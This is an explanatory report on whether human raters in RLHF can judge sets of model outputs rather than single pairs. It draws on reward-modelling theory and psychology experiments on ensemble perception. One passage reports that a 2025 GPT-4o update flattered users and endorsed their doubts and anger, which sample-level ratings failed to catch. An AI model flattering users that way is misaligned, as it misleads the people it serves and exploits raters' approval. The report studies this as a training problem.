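# Can human raters compare sets of model outputs rather than single pairs?

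## What comparing sets of outputs means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Usually a person picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Some researchers have proposed that the person instead look at several outputs from each of two systems and decide which system is better overall, or which set of outputs is more varied or better balanced. This only helps if people can make such judgements accurately, which depends on human attention, memory and perception. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from psychologists who were studying something other than AI.

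### How human feedback trains a model

Suppose a city planner asks two chatbots, A and B, to describe a method to improve urban transportation. Each chatbot generates its words partly at random, so the planner can ask each one eight times and get eight different answers. RLHF uses people's opinions of such answers to change a chatbot.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the model itself, and sent them in pairs to hired labellers, who chose the better of the two. Their public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. They used the labellers' choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a post and one summary and outputs a single number estimating the summary's quality. They then trained the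 summariser by reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores each summary it produces and the training program adjusts it to produce summaries that score higher. The team could then collect new comparisons on the new summaries and repeat the process.

The step from choices to numbers rests on an assumption about how people choose. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It gives every output a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person prefers output a to output b at

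P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. During reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the summariser moved away from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

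RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The other parts include imitation of example answers and rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct solution in mathematics. Many teams also replace some or all of the human judges with AI ones. Where no program can check the result, much of the training still relies on preferences, as with style and matters of taste that people find hard to quantify.

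### Policies and samples

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system acts. It assigns to each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire answer, so chatbot A's policy for the planner's prompt is the full range of answers A could give, with a probability attached to each. A sample is one answer drawn from that range. Nobody sees a policy directly, and the planner has only eight samples from A's and eight from B's.

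Sample-level feedback is a human verdict on individual outputs, such as which of two answers is better. Policy-level feedback is a verdict on a whole policy, which a person gives after seeing several of its outputs or a summary of them. The labellers for Stiennon and colleagues gave only sample-level feedback, although the aim was a better policy. The training program used their verdicts to change the policy by raising its expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the policy might produce.

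Sample-level and policy-level verdicts can disagree. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a small trial before launch had seemed to show that users liked the update. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers, whose job was to spend long stretches with each new model, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI doesn't use the terms "sample-level" and "policy-level", but the users' ratings were mostly sample-level and the testers' unease was policy-level. The testers' vague impression of the whole model proved sounder here than the users' ratings of its answers, though this is one case,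 told in hindsight, and the testers had not identified flattery as the problem (some were more worried about tone and style).

### Four tasks that look alike

In the simplest task, the planner reads one answer from chatbot A and one from chatbot B and picks one. Eight answers from each chatbot make 64 possible pairs, and each choice covers only one pair. B's answer may win because B is the better chatbot, or because that answer was unusually good for B.

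A rater can also put K answers in order from best to worst, which is called K-wise ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings of four to nine answers. This feedback is still sample-level, because each ranking breaks up into K(K−1)/2 pairs of single answers, or 36 pairs for nine answers, and the reward model trained on them scored one answer at a time. The pairs from a single ranking also overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it matched its training data too closely to work well on new cases, so they had to keep each ranking's pairs together. The benefit of ranking is mainly that it gets more data from each hour of labelling, though Kaufmann and colleagues point out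 that it burdens the rater more than a simple choice does. Image generators that display several pictures and record which one the user selects, as Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, also collect sample-level feedback.

A win rate is the percentage of pairwise comparisons in which raters prefer a policy's output. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a policy's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, scored 61%, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate examples, scored 43%. A win rate describes a policy, but it is calculated from judgments of single outputs, and no rater judges the policy itself.

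That arithmetic may not agree with average quality, which is the mean of the individual outputs' scores. Suppose all eight of A's answers deserve a 7, while B has five answers worth 8 and three worth 2. A planner who always picks the better answer will choose B in 40 of the 64 pairs, a win rate of 62.5%, even though A's average is 7 and B's is 5.75. If the planner sometimes picks the worse of two close answers, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts with these scores as inputs, B's expected win rate drops to about 46% and both measures favor A. Which chatbot is better overall therefore depends partly on whether the question is about win rate or average quality, and a rater asked only "which is better?" has to guess which is meant.

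In a set comparison, the planner sees all sixteen answers, grouped by chatbot, and gives one verdict on the two groups, so the set size is eight. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) build a training algorithm on this task in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. Their rater receives two batches of outputs and returns a single bit, 0 or 1, to mark the batch with the higher average reward. They give the example of people who watch several drone flights under each of two controllers and say which controller flies better. They also write that evaluators of language models typically look at several responses from each candidate before judging. But the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT and for the Reddit summariser compared or ranked single outputs.

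### Average quality and set properties

The planner could check a verdict on average quality by scoring each of the sixteen answers separately and seeing whether the chatbot with the higher mean score also won the set comparison. No such check exists for properties such as variety, balance and consistency, which belong to the set rather than to any single output.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates variety with the planner's prompt and two sets of five answers. One set proposes more frequent buses and trains, ride-sharing apps, bike-sharing, car-free zones and better streets for pedestrians. The other proposes electric buses, smart parking meters, carpools, dynamic road tolls and upgraded traffic systems. Wang and colleagues present the first set as broader, arguing that the second keeps to technology and management. Variety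 is harder to judge than it sounds, though, and a reader could fairly disagree because the second set also contains five distinct ideas.

Their other illustration is clearer, and they go on to use it in training. Suppose the planner asks both chatbots for a picture with the prompt "a software engineer", again eight times each. Nobody has reason here to prefer one picture to another because it shows a man or a woman. But if A's eight pictures all show men and B's show five men and three women, many people will think A's set is worse, even though they can find no fault with any picture in it.

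A reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot represent a preference about the balance of women and men across a set. Write r(w) for the score of a picture of a woman, r(m) for that of a man, and p for the share of women among a chatbot's pictures. The average score is p × r(w) + (1 − p) × r(m), a straight line in p. If the two scores are equal, every mix does equally well. If they differ, the best policy draws only women or only men. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model still takes no account of anyone's opinion about balance: with equal scores, the penalty keeps the mix where it was before training, and with unequal scores, the final mix depends on the size of the penalty.

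The mix before such training therefore matters, and in current image generators it can be extreme. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, generated 500 images from prompts based on university course material. For prompts about programming alone, GPT Image 2 produced 64 images with a single person in them, and all 64 showed men. Imagen 4 produced 48, of which 45 showed men and none showed a recognisable woman. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce only men in about one in 256 sets of eight images, so a rater who sees eight pictures of men has good reason to suspect an imbalance that one picture could not reveal. Scenes of people programming together were far more even, with 114 men and 105 women from GPT Image 2. A rater can see the balance within a single image if it shows a crowd, so whether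 balance is a property of the set depends on how much one output contains.

Two careful raters could count correctly and still disagree about which set is better, because they may differ on how much balance is enough. Entezami and colleagues cite a survey in which men made up about 74% of bachelor's students in computer science in the United States. In a set of eight pictures, six men would roughly match that share, and four would give parity.

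Some skews are also too slight to show up in eight outputs. Entezami and colleagues had language models assign fictional students to project teams. When a student's skills suited both core programming and interface design, the odds that GPT-4.1 assigned the student to core programming were 2.53 times as high for students with men's names as for those with women's names. Each of these assignments looked reasonable by itself, and the pattern appeared only in statistics over thousands of them. A rater comparing two sets of eight could easily have judged both fair.

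### What the evidence has to answer

Zhang and colleagues expect that judging batches "should not be essentially harder" than judging single outputs, as long as the batches are "not unbearably large". In their mathematics, they assume a rater who always identifies the batch with the higher average. Whether human raters can judge batches this easily is an empirical question, which can be divided into three parts.

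Perfection is an unfair standard for judging how accurately people average, because people disagree even when comparing single answers. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another on only about 73% of such comparisons. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, which skill at averaging would not remove. To isolate the averaging itself, an experimenter has to know the right answer in advance, either because the items have a measurable size or value, or because the same person has already scored them one by one.

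How many outputs people can compare at once depends on the kind of output. Eight pictures fit on one screen. Two sets of eight 200-word answers come to 3,200 words of reading, and by the end the planner may be comparing only what they remember from two or three answers in each set. Their verdict would then be based on much less than the full sets.

Individual items can distort a rater's verdict on a whole set. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or item on a later judgement. For example, a rater who sees an unusually good first answer from A may judge the next fifteen against it. Salience is an item's power to draw attention, so one disastrous answer among eight may count for far more than an eighth of the total. Uneven weighting occurs even within single answers. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has a disproportionate effect on the preference. These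 distortions harm training more than random error of the same size because they do not cancel out when a developer pools many raters' verdicts.

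## What a perfect rater would gain from seeing sets

If raters could average perfectly, the value of showing them sets would depend on how output quality varies. When a policy is occasionally brilliant or occasionally terrible, single-pair comparisons can favor the wrong policy, and a perfect rater who sees sets can correct this. If quality follows a bell curve, the same rater is right only a few percentage points more often than a majority of separate pair votes, and fairly ordinary human errors could eliminate that advantage.

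### An algorithm that asks about batches

Zhang and colleagues designed their algorithm for tasks in which the system chooses an action at each of several steps, such as a drone flight. The algorithm starts from the last step and works backwards. To compare two actions, it runs M flights that begin with one and M that begin with the other, and a person judges which batch has the higher average reward. It repeats these comparisons until one action's share of wins is clearly above half against every other action. A chatbot that produces a whole answer at once has only one step, so the person just compares M answers from one policy with M from another.

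The method works only if the better option wins more than half of its contests. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so once

M = Ω(D²/Δ²).

M is the set size, D is the highest reward one sample can earn on a scale that starts at 0, and Δ is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best options. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of", and the proof uses a multiple of 8. The condition is needed because the average reward of M samples differs by chance from the policy's true average. This difference grows with D and shrinks with the square root of M, so a gap half as wide needs four times as many samples. The chance that the worse option's set has the higher average is at most exp(−MΔ²/(2D²)), which is below 2% when M = 8D²/Δ².

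The proof assumes a rater who never makes a mistake, however small the difference between two batches and however large the batches are. Zhang and colleagues collected no human judgements to support this assumption. They are optimistic about human raters only because they find it plausible that people could compare batches, and they suggest that comparison may be easier when the two batches start from the same situation and resemble each other.

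A year later, Zhang and Ying (2025) were more cautious in *Sign-SZPO*. They write that people "may not accurately aggregate the returns of a large batch" and that smaller batches are therefore preferable. But they also show that the smallest gap between policies that a rater can reliably detect shrinks roughly in proportion to D/√M (in the symbols used above), which favours large batches. They recommend batches as large as the rater can handle, but don't estimate how large that is.

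### A policy that is brilliant one time in ten

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why single comparisons can fail. A risky policy earns a reward of D with probability 1/D and 1 − ε otherwise, where ε is between 0 and 1. A steady policy always earns 1. With D = 10 and ε = 0.5, the risky policy earns 10 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise. Its average is 1.45, which is 0.45 better than the steady policy.

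In a comparison of single outputs, though, the risky policy wins only when it produces a 10, which happens 10% of the time. Larger sets help because a single 10 raises the average above 1 in sets of up to 18 outputs. For a set of M outputs within that limit, the risky policy's chance of winning is the chance of drawing at least one 10, or 1 − 0.9^M.

| Set size | Chance that the risky (better) policy wins |
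|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 16 | 81% |

With seven outputs from each policy, a perfect rater favours the right one more often than not. The general guarantee would require 3,951, because it covers the worst case for any pattern of rewards between 0 and 10. Larger sets don't always improve the odds. The risky policy's chance of winning drops from 85% with sets of 18 to 61% with sets of 20, though it never falls back below half. The drop occurs because a set of 20 with one 10 and nineteen ordinary outputs totals 19.5, just short of the steady policy's 20, so the risky policy needs two 10s to win.

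If a rater sees 16 outputs from each policy but forms an impression from only four of them, chosen roughly at random, the result is the same as if the rater had seen only four. The risky policy, which is the better one, then wins 34% of the time, instead of the 81% it would win if the rater used all 16. Adding raters makes this worse. If 101 raters judged this way, each with fresh sets, the majority would pick the better policy less than once in a thousand attempts.

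A rater who focused on the rare 10 would do better in this example, but partly by luck. The same rater could easily favour a policy that earned 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, even though its average is only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this example with D = 10, using a program as the perfect rater. With sets of 2 and 4, the algorithm settled on the wrong policy. More contests would not have helped, because the better option loses most contests at those sizes. With larger sets it found the right policy, and the total number of outputs it needed first fell and then rose as the sets grew. Their formula for that total has M in the numerator and the square of the distance between the win probability and one half in the denominator. With sets of 7, the win probability is only two percentage points above one half, so learning takes about 90 times as many outputs as with sets of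 16. Beyond some size, enlarging the sets adds more outputs per contest than it saves by reducing the number of contests.

### Rare disasters, and whether the average is the right goal

Single comparisons can also favour an option that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) considers one option that always earns 0 and another that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 the tenth time. The second option wins 90% of single comparisons although its average is −1.1, and training on those comparisons moves a policy towards it. A perfect rater would again need sets of seven before the safe option won more than half the time, because seven is the smallest size at which a set from the second option is more likely than not to contain a −20. This case seems more worrying for chatbots, because a model that is slightly more pleasant in most conversations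 but dangerous in a few would win most single comparisons.

The problem arises partly because the rater is perfect. Zhang and Ying trace the conflict in *Sign-SZPO* to the link function, the curve that converts a difference in reward into a probability of voting for the better output. For a perfect rater, this curve is a step. The better output is certain to get the vote whether it leads by 0.5 or by 9, so the votes carry no information about the size of the lead. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula is less certain when the difference is small. In the example with D = 10, such a rater votes for the steady policy's 1 over the risky policy's 0.5 only 62% of the time, and the risky policy wins 44% of single comparisons overall, up from 10% with a perfect rater.

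A straight-line link function removes the conflict. Suppose each extra point of reward adds five percentage points to the chance of a vote. The risky policy then wins 95% of the comparisons in which it produces a 10 and 47.5% of the rest, for an overall win rate of just over 52%. This equals 50% plus five percentage points for each point of the true 0.45-point gap in average reward. With a straight line, the expected vote depends only on the difference between the averages, so single pairs are enough to identify the better policy. Nobody knows how straight the curve is for human judges of chatbot answers, and it probably varies with the task.

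Some researchers would deny that there is anything to fix. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists when people only report which output they prefer. On this view, the steady policy is better than the risky one because people would choose its output nine times in ten, and a set comparison that favored the risky policy would be measuring something different.

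That is a reasonable position on matters of taste, where it's hard to say what a reward of 10 would mean, but it is less convincing for a medical chatbot. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models compared on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has better spelling and style on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would still want the first because correcting the error is a much bigger improvement, and a win rate doesn't measure the size of improvements.

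### When quality follows a bell curve

Both examples depend on lopsided rewards. In a new, unpublished calculation, the gain from sets is much smaller when quality varies symmetrically. Suppose the quality of each policy's outputs follows a bell curve with the same spread, and the better policy's average is a modest 0.3 standard deviations higher. Raters judge nine outputs from each policy, either as nine separate pairs or as two sets of nine.

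| Method | Chance that the better policy wins |
|---|---|
| One pair | 58% |
| Majority of nine separate pair votes | 70% |
| Sets of nine, rater averages all nine | 74% |
| Sets of nine, rater averages six | 70% |
| Sets of nine, rater averages four | 66% |
| Sets of nine, rater averages three | 64% |

Separate pair votes and the set comparison require the same reading. Perfect averaging gains four percentage points, about as much as five more pair votes would have added. A rater who effectively averages only six of the nine outputs gains nothing, and one who averages four does worse than with separate pair votes.

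The break-even point is easy to derive for small differences. Set the spread of each policy's outputs to 1 and call the difference between the two averages d. Within one pair, the difference in quality averages d, with a standard deviation of √2. Averaging n pairs cuts that standard deviation to √(2/n), so for a perfect rater of sets the ratio of signal to noise is

d / √(2/n) = d√(n/2).

With separate votes, the better policy wins each pair with a probability of about ½ + d/(2√π). Its share of n votes has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so the ratio is

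[d/(2√π)] / [1/(2√n)] = d√(n/π).

The square of this ratio measures the information, since it doubles when the number of pairs doubles. The square is n/π for votes and n/2 for averages, so votes carry 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in averages. A hundred separate votes therefore give as much information as a perfect average of about 64 pairs. Votes lose the rest because they record who won but not by how much.

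A rater who sees n outputs from each policy but effectively averages only m of them has a ratio of d√(m/2). This is lower than the figure for separate votes when m/n is less than 2/π, so a rater has to make effective use of about 64% of each set to match separate votes. Experiments on human averaging can test whether people use that much.

The 64% figure assumes bell curves, and fatter tails favour separate votes. If the difference within a pair follows a double-exponential curve, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, separate votes carry twice as much information as even a perfect average, because a few extreme outputs distort the average. Errors in reading individual outputs don't change the break-even point if they are independent and bell-shaped, because they widen the spread equally for both methods. An error in the final comparison of overall impressions does more damage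 to set comparisons, because reading more outputs doesn't reduce it.

Ranking is also a strong alternative to comparing sets. A perfect rater who put all eighteen outputs in a single order would settle all 81 pairs that contain one output from each policy. Counting the wins among those pairs keeps about 3/π of the information, or 95%, so a set comparison could add very little. However, most people would find it tedious to rank eighteen long answers, and the ranking would still lead to the wrong verdict on the lopsided policies.

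### Recovering averages without sets

If the planner can score single answers on a scale whose points mean the same thing throughout, nobody needs to see a set to measure average quality. In the example of the risky and steady policies, scores of 10, 0.5 and 1 would show the risky policy's advantage once the planner had scored enough outputs to include a representative share of 10s.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a version of this. They distinguish ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of two responses, from cardinal feedback, which also gives the size of the difference. No training algorithm that relies on ordinal feedback alone can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Training does find that model when it has enough cardinal feedback on pairs of single responses to cover every prompt and response. In their medical example, correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement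 in style is worth 0.2, so the values are easy to add up.

They collected such feedback by asking labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers gave amounts for each of more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. One of the highest amounts was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures, while a labeller offered far less for a slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. This suggests the amounts contain real information, although a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage in predicting them. The amounts are also hypothetical, because the labellers never paid anything.

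Scores also have weaknesses. Yu found that AI judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing outcomes than when scoring them one by one, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. People may differ from AI judges, but researchers have long preferred comparisons for human raters because they worry that scores are noisy and badly calibrated. Training can also discard the size of a difference that a rater supplied. Yu tested GRPO, a common method that divides scores by their spread within each group of outputs. Training with it led to the option with the rare −20 in all 20 runs, whereas training on the unscaled scores led to the safe one.

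A reward model can turn comparisons into scores. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes a procedure that asks raters to make the same comparison many times, takes each side's share of the votes, and inverts the link function to find the difference in reward. Under Bradley–Terry, an 88% share means a lead of two points. The program can then average the recovered rewards for each policy, just as it would average graded scores.

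This takes many votes when differences are large. A Bradley–Terry rater prefers an output worth 1 to an output worth 10 about once in 8,100 votes, and to an output worth 9 about once in 3,000. Telling a 9 from a 10 this way takes thousands of votes on one pair, which is why *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Outputs of intermediate quality help because the model can add up several smaller differences. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain one vote per pair, and a spelling mistake and a dangerous medical claim can both lose nearly every vote, in which case the fitted model treats them as equally bad.

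*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes ZPG, an algorithm that needs neither sets nor a reward model. It pairs an output from the current policy with one from a slightly altered copy, collects votes on the pair from several raters, and uses a link function to convert the split into a difference in reward. Averaged over many pairs, these differences show whether the alteration helped. The link function also has to be right.

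In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a simulated running robot, with programs as raters. The robot's average return was 1,734 when the votes followed the Bradley–Terry curve that ZPG assumes, but 1,346 when they followed a straight line. With Sign-SZPO, which uses only the direction of the majority vote, the return fell from 1,589 to 1,542. Its theory calls for large batches, but these tests used a single run from each policy. Zhang and Ying explain that the robot's behaviour involved little randomness, so one run was a good guide to the policy.

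Comparing sets is therefore a convenience for measuring average quality. It is most useful when rewards are lopsided, when nobody trusts graded scores, and when the link function is unknown or close to a step function. A rater who is bad at averaging quality across a set would lose much of this benefit.

### Properties that single scores miss

But scoring answers one at a time cannot detect variety. Suppose one chatbot gives the planner the same good proposal every time, while another gives eight different proposals of equal quality. Every answer from either chatbot scores 8, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the chatbots, no matter how many answers the planner scores or how well a reward model fits. Votes on separate pairs also fail, because every pair is a tie.

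The perfect rater that Zhang and colleagues assume also couldn't choose between the sets, because it compares average rewards, which are equal. Their review of related work mentions research on objectives that are not simple sums, including submodular ones, in which an item typically adds less when similar items are already there. Their batch question doesn't cover such objectives. Learning about variety requires showing the rater a set and asking about its variety.

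The gain can be calculated for balance, and the figures here are again this report's own. Suppose one image generator draws women half the time and another draws them 20% of the time, and a rater who counts perfectly has to say which set is closer to an even split. With one picture from each generator, the rater learns nothing. With two from each, the rater picks the balanced generator 34% of the time and the other 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. With eight from each, the rater picks the balanced generator 73% of the time but still picks the other 10% of the time, because the balanced generator sometimes produces a lopsided set by chance.

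Even sets of two help, because the chance that two pictures show one man and one woman is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of women, and this is highest at an even split. A program could therefore ask raters many small questions ("do these two differ?") and average the answers. This method can measure any property that depends only on how pairs of outputs relate. Larger sets are needed when the property involves many outputs at once, such as whether five proposals together cover the main ways of getting around a city.

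Labeling single outputs can sometimes replace comparing sets. If someone marks each picture as showing a man or a woman, a program can count the marks, and a person can decide separately what balance is acceptable. But someone has to think of the feature beforehand, and the testers who sensed something off about GPT-4o could not have said which feature to count.

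## How accurately people average simple visual features

Ensemble perception is the ability to judge a summary of a group, such as its average, without retaining each member. Psychologists have studied it mostly with circles, tilted lines and coloured discs shown on a screen for a second or less. People can average such items almost as precisely as they can judge one item, but they gain much less precision from a large set than a perfect averager would.

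### Knowing the mean without knowing the members

Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, showed two students a group of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second. Each group contained four sizes in equal numbers. The student then saw a single test spot and said whether it was larger or smaller than the group's mean size. In some groups each size was 5% larger than the one below it, and in others it was 40% larger. Ariely reported thresholds of 4–6% for the groups with 5% steps and 6–12% for those with 40% steps. The threshold is roughly the difference between the test spot and the mean at which a person answers correctly 84% of the time.

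The same students knew very little about the individual spots. When Ariely asked whether a test spot had been in the group, they said yes about as often to sizes that were absent as to sizes that were present, as long as the size fell within the group's range, even for groups of four. When they had to choose between a spot from the group and a new one, they did only slightly better than chance.

Averaging alone would produce some of this contrast. If a person misjudges each spot by a random amount with standard deviation s, the errors partly cancel, and the error in the average of n spots has a standard deviation of only s/√n (Alvarez, 2011, *Representing multiple objects as an ensemble enhances visual cognition*). Ariely simulated an observer who makes such errors and then averages perfectly. An error of 12% per spot was enough to reproduce the students' accuracy on the mean, but it took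 an error of 40% to reproduce their failure to recognise members. Ariely therefore suggested that the visual system represents the group and discards the individuals. Alvarez describes later work on other tasks in which people's poor accuracy on individuals fully predicted their good accuracy on the group, so people may keep an imprecise impression of each item. On either account, a rater could judge a set accurately but be unable to identify the outputs that led to that judgment.

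Chong and Treisman (2003), in *Representation of statistical properties*, used a task closer to a set comparison. Five people, including Chong, saw two groups of 12 circles side by side for a fifth of a second and said which group had the larger mean size. They needed a difference of 6–8% in diameter to be right 75% of the time. They did about as well when each side held 12 identical circles or a single circle, although neither of those tasks requires averaging. The difference they needed rose only to about 8% with displays as short as 50 milliseconds, and to about 10% with a two-second gap between the groups.

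These were small experiments with many trials per person, but the result also holds for larger groups of untrained people. In *Is There a Common Summary Statistical Process for Representing the Mean*, Yang, Tokita and Ishiguchi (2018) showed 30 students drawings of 12 strawberries for about a quarter of a second and found a threshold of 8%. The students also overestimated the mean by about 9%, and some said the larger strawberries were hard to ignore, which may be a mild case of amplification.

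Asking people directly for the average also seems to help. *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception* (Khayat, Pavlovskaya and Hochstein, 2023) tested 96 online crowd workers on sets of eight items that varied in size, tilt or brightness. The workers' answers followed the mean more precisely when they were asked about the mean than when they were asked which items had appeared. But the questions about the mean always came in the later sessions, so practice may explain some of the difference.

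### Estimating how many items a person uses

The number of items a person used in a judgement can't be determined from a threshold alone. Someone who sees two items clearly and ignores the rest may be as accurate as someone who uses every item but sees each one poorly. The equivalent-noise method distinguishes these cases by measuring how a person's errors grow as the items become more varied. *Five dichotomies in the psychophysics of ensemble perception* (Solomon, 2020) illustrates the method with an experiment in which Solomon was one of the observers.

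Eight striped patches appeared in a ring for 0.42 seconds, and the observer then rotated another patch to match their average tilt. On some trials all eight patches had the same tilt. On others the tilts varied at random around a mean, with a standard deviation of 16°. When the tilts are identical, it doesn't matter which patches the observer uses, so all the error comes from imprecise vision or memory. When they vary, someone who uses only a few patches makes an additional error, because a small sample can differ a good deal from the mean of the distribution. The model combines the two sources:

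error² = (internal noise² + spread²) / M.

The error is the standard deviation of the observer's answers around the true mean, the internal noise is the standard deviation of the error in perceiving one patch, and the spread is the standard deviation of the tilts. M, the effective sample size, is the number of patches that a perfect averager with the same internal noise would need to average to match the observer's accuracy.

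Solomon's fitted values imply errors of about 8.5° with identical tilts and 15.6° with varied ones. Subtracting one squared error from the other eliminates the internal noise:

15.6² − 8.5² = 16² / M,

so M is about 1.5. Putting this back into the formula for identical tilts gives an internal noise of 8.5 × √1.5, or 10.4°. A perfect averager with that much noise who used all eight patches would have been off by less than 7° on the varied trials.

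An M of one and a half could mean that Solomon used one patch on some trials and several on others, or gave the patches unequal weight. M is therefore a minimum for the number of items that affect a person's answer. When the set size stays the same, researchers also can't use this method to tell whether the noise enters before or after the averaging, because both versions of the model fit equally well and give the same M. In an earlier experiment that varied the set size, Solomon found evidence of both kinds of noise.

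Florey, Clifford and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial limitations in averaging social cues*, applied the method to crowds. Observers saw 16 faces for 300 milliseconds and judged whether the average face was looking left or right. The effective sample size was 0.94 for eye direction and 2.31 for head direction. The value of 0.94 means that observers did slightly worse than a perfect averager would with a single face.

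The likely reason is that people can't make out small eyes at the edge of their vision. Enlarging the eyes and removing the rest of the face raised the effective sample size to 2.2. Florey and colleagues also found that the faces near the centre influenced the observers' answers most. Traffic cones gave about the same result as heads, so the skill doesn't seem specific to faces. Results varied widely between observers, two of whom had effective sample sizes of 4.8 and 2.0 for the same heads. The display was deliberately too short for people to look from face to face, and they might have used many more faces if they'd had longer.

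Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018), in *Ensemble Perception*, plotted estimates from 21 studies and found that people effectively use about the square root of the number of items, or roughly three items out of eight and four out of 16. If raters judged outputs this way, set comparisons would beat separate pair votes only with sets of two, because the share of items effectively used falls below the break-even point of 64% with sets of three. The square-root rule is rough because the studies differed in their methods and in what people had to average, and Whitney and Yamanashi Leib used the lower figure whenever a study gave a range.

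### Could people be using only one or two items?

Myczek and Simons (2008), in *Better than average*, challenged the idea that people take in the whole set. Their simulations showed that someone who strategically picked one or two items and averaged only those could be about as accurate as the people in some experiments. The results of those experiments could therefore be explained without a special ability to summarise groups.

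The argument is strongest when the items are alike. The sizes in Ariely's similar groups had a standard deviation of about 5.5%, so a student who remembered one random spot exactly and treated it as the mean would have had a threshold of about 5.5%, within the range Ariely measured. In the dissimilar groups, the standard deviation was about 38%, and a student would have had to remember about six of the 16 spots perfectly, chosen at random, to reach a threshold of even 12%. Fewer spots could be enough if the student chose them well. Similarly, if all of a chatbot's answers are about equally good, a rater can judge the set accurately from one of them, so that accuracy isn't evidence that the rater averaged the answers.

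One shortcut is to compare only the largest circle in each group. This works perfectly if both groups have the same mix of sizes, because the group with the larger mean then also has the larger maximum. Chong and Treisman had already tested for such shortcuts by giving the two groups different mixes. For example, one group might have 12 identical circles while the other had six small and six large ones. The threshold rose only from about 8% to about 10%, so most of the participants' accuracy can't have come from comparing individual circles.

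Chong, Joo and colleagues (2008) replied to Myczek and Simons with an experiment that mixed two sets together and told people only afterwards which set to judge. Anyone who relied on one or two items would have had to spread them over both sets, but accuracy did not fall significantly. In *Better than average?*, Ariely (2008) called the simulations an "intriguing existence proof" but wanted them to cover more experiments and model human errors more realistically. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib also cite experiments by Allik and colleagues and by Solomon and colleagues, in which people judged the average size of a set of circles or how much the sizes varied. People did this with an efficiency of 60–75% and combined at least three circles.

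Tokita, Ueda and Ishiguchi (2016), in *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, measured efficiency in a different way. They first tested how accurately each of four experienced observers could judge the size of a single dot shown alone. The observers then saw 2, 4, 9 or 16 dots for half a second and judged whether a test dot was larger or smaller than the average. Tokita and colleagues compared each observer with a simulated one that used every dot, perceived each dot as accurately as the real observer perceived a dot shown alone, and averaged without mistakes. They defined efficiency as

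(d′ of the person / d′ of the simulated observer)²,

where d′ measures how well someone can tell "larger" from "smaller". Efficiency was near 100% for two dots and about 60% for nine and for 16.

The 60% figure therefore compares observers with an ideal that loses no precision when attending to many dots. It is not the percentage of correct answers or the share of dots used. If observers had used both dots in a set of two and nearly ten in a set of 16, their d′ should have more than doubled from the smaller set to the larger, but it didn't change significantly. Errors made after averaging, such as memory errors, could explain the mismatch if they also affected the simulated observer. In that case, observers actually used less than 60% of the larger sets, and even 60% is just below the break-even point.

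Tokita and colleagues also simulated an observer that sampled at most four dots. Real observers did better than this simulation at every set size. Tokita and colleagues concluded that people do not subsample, but the result is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems.

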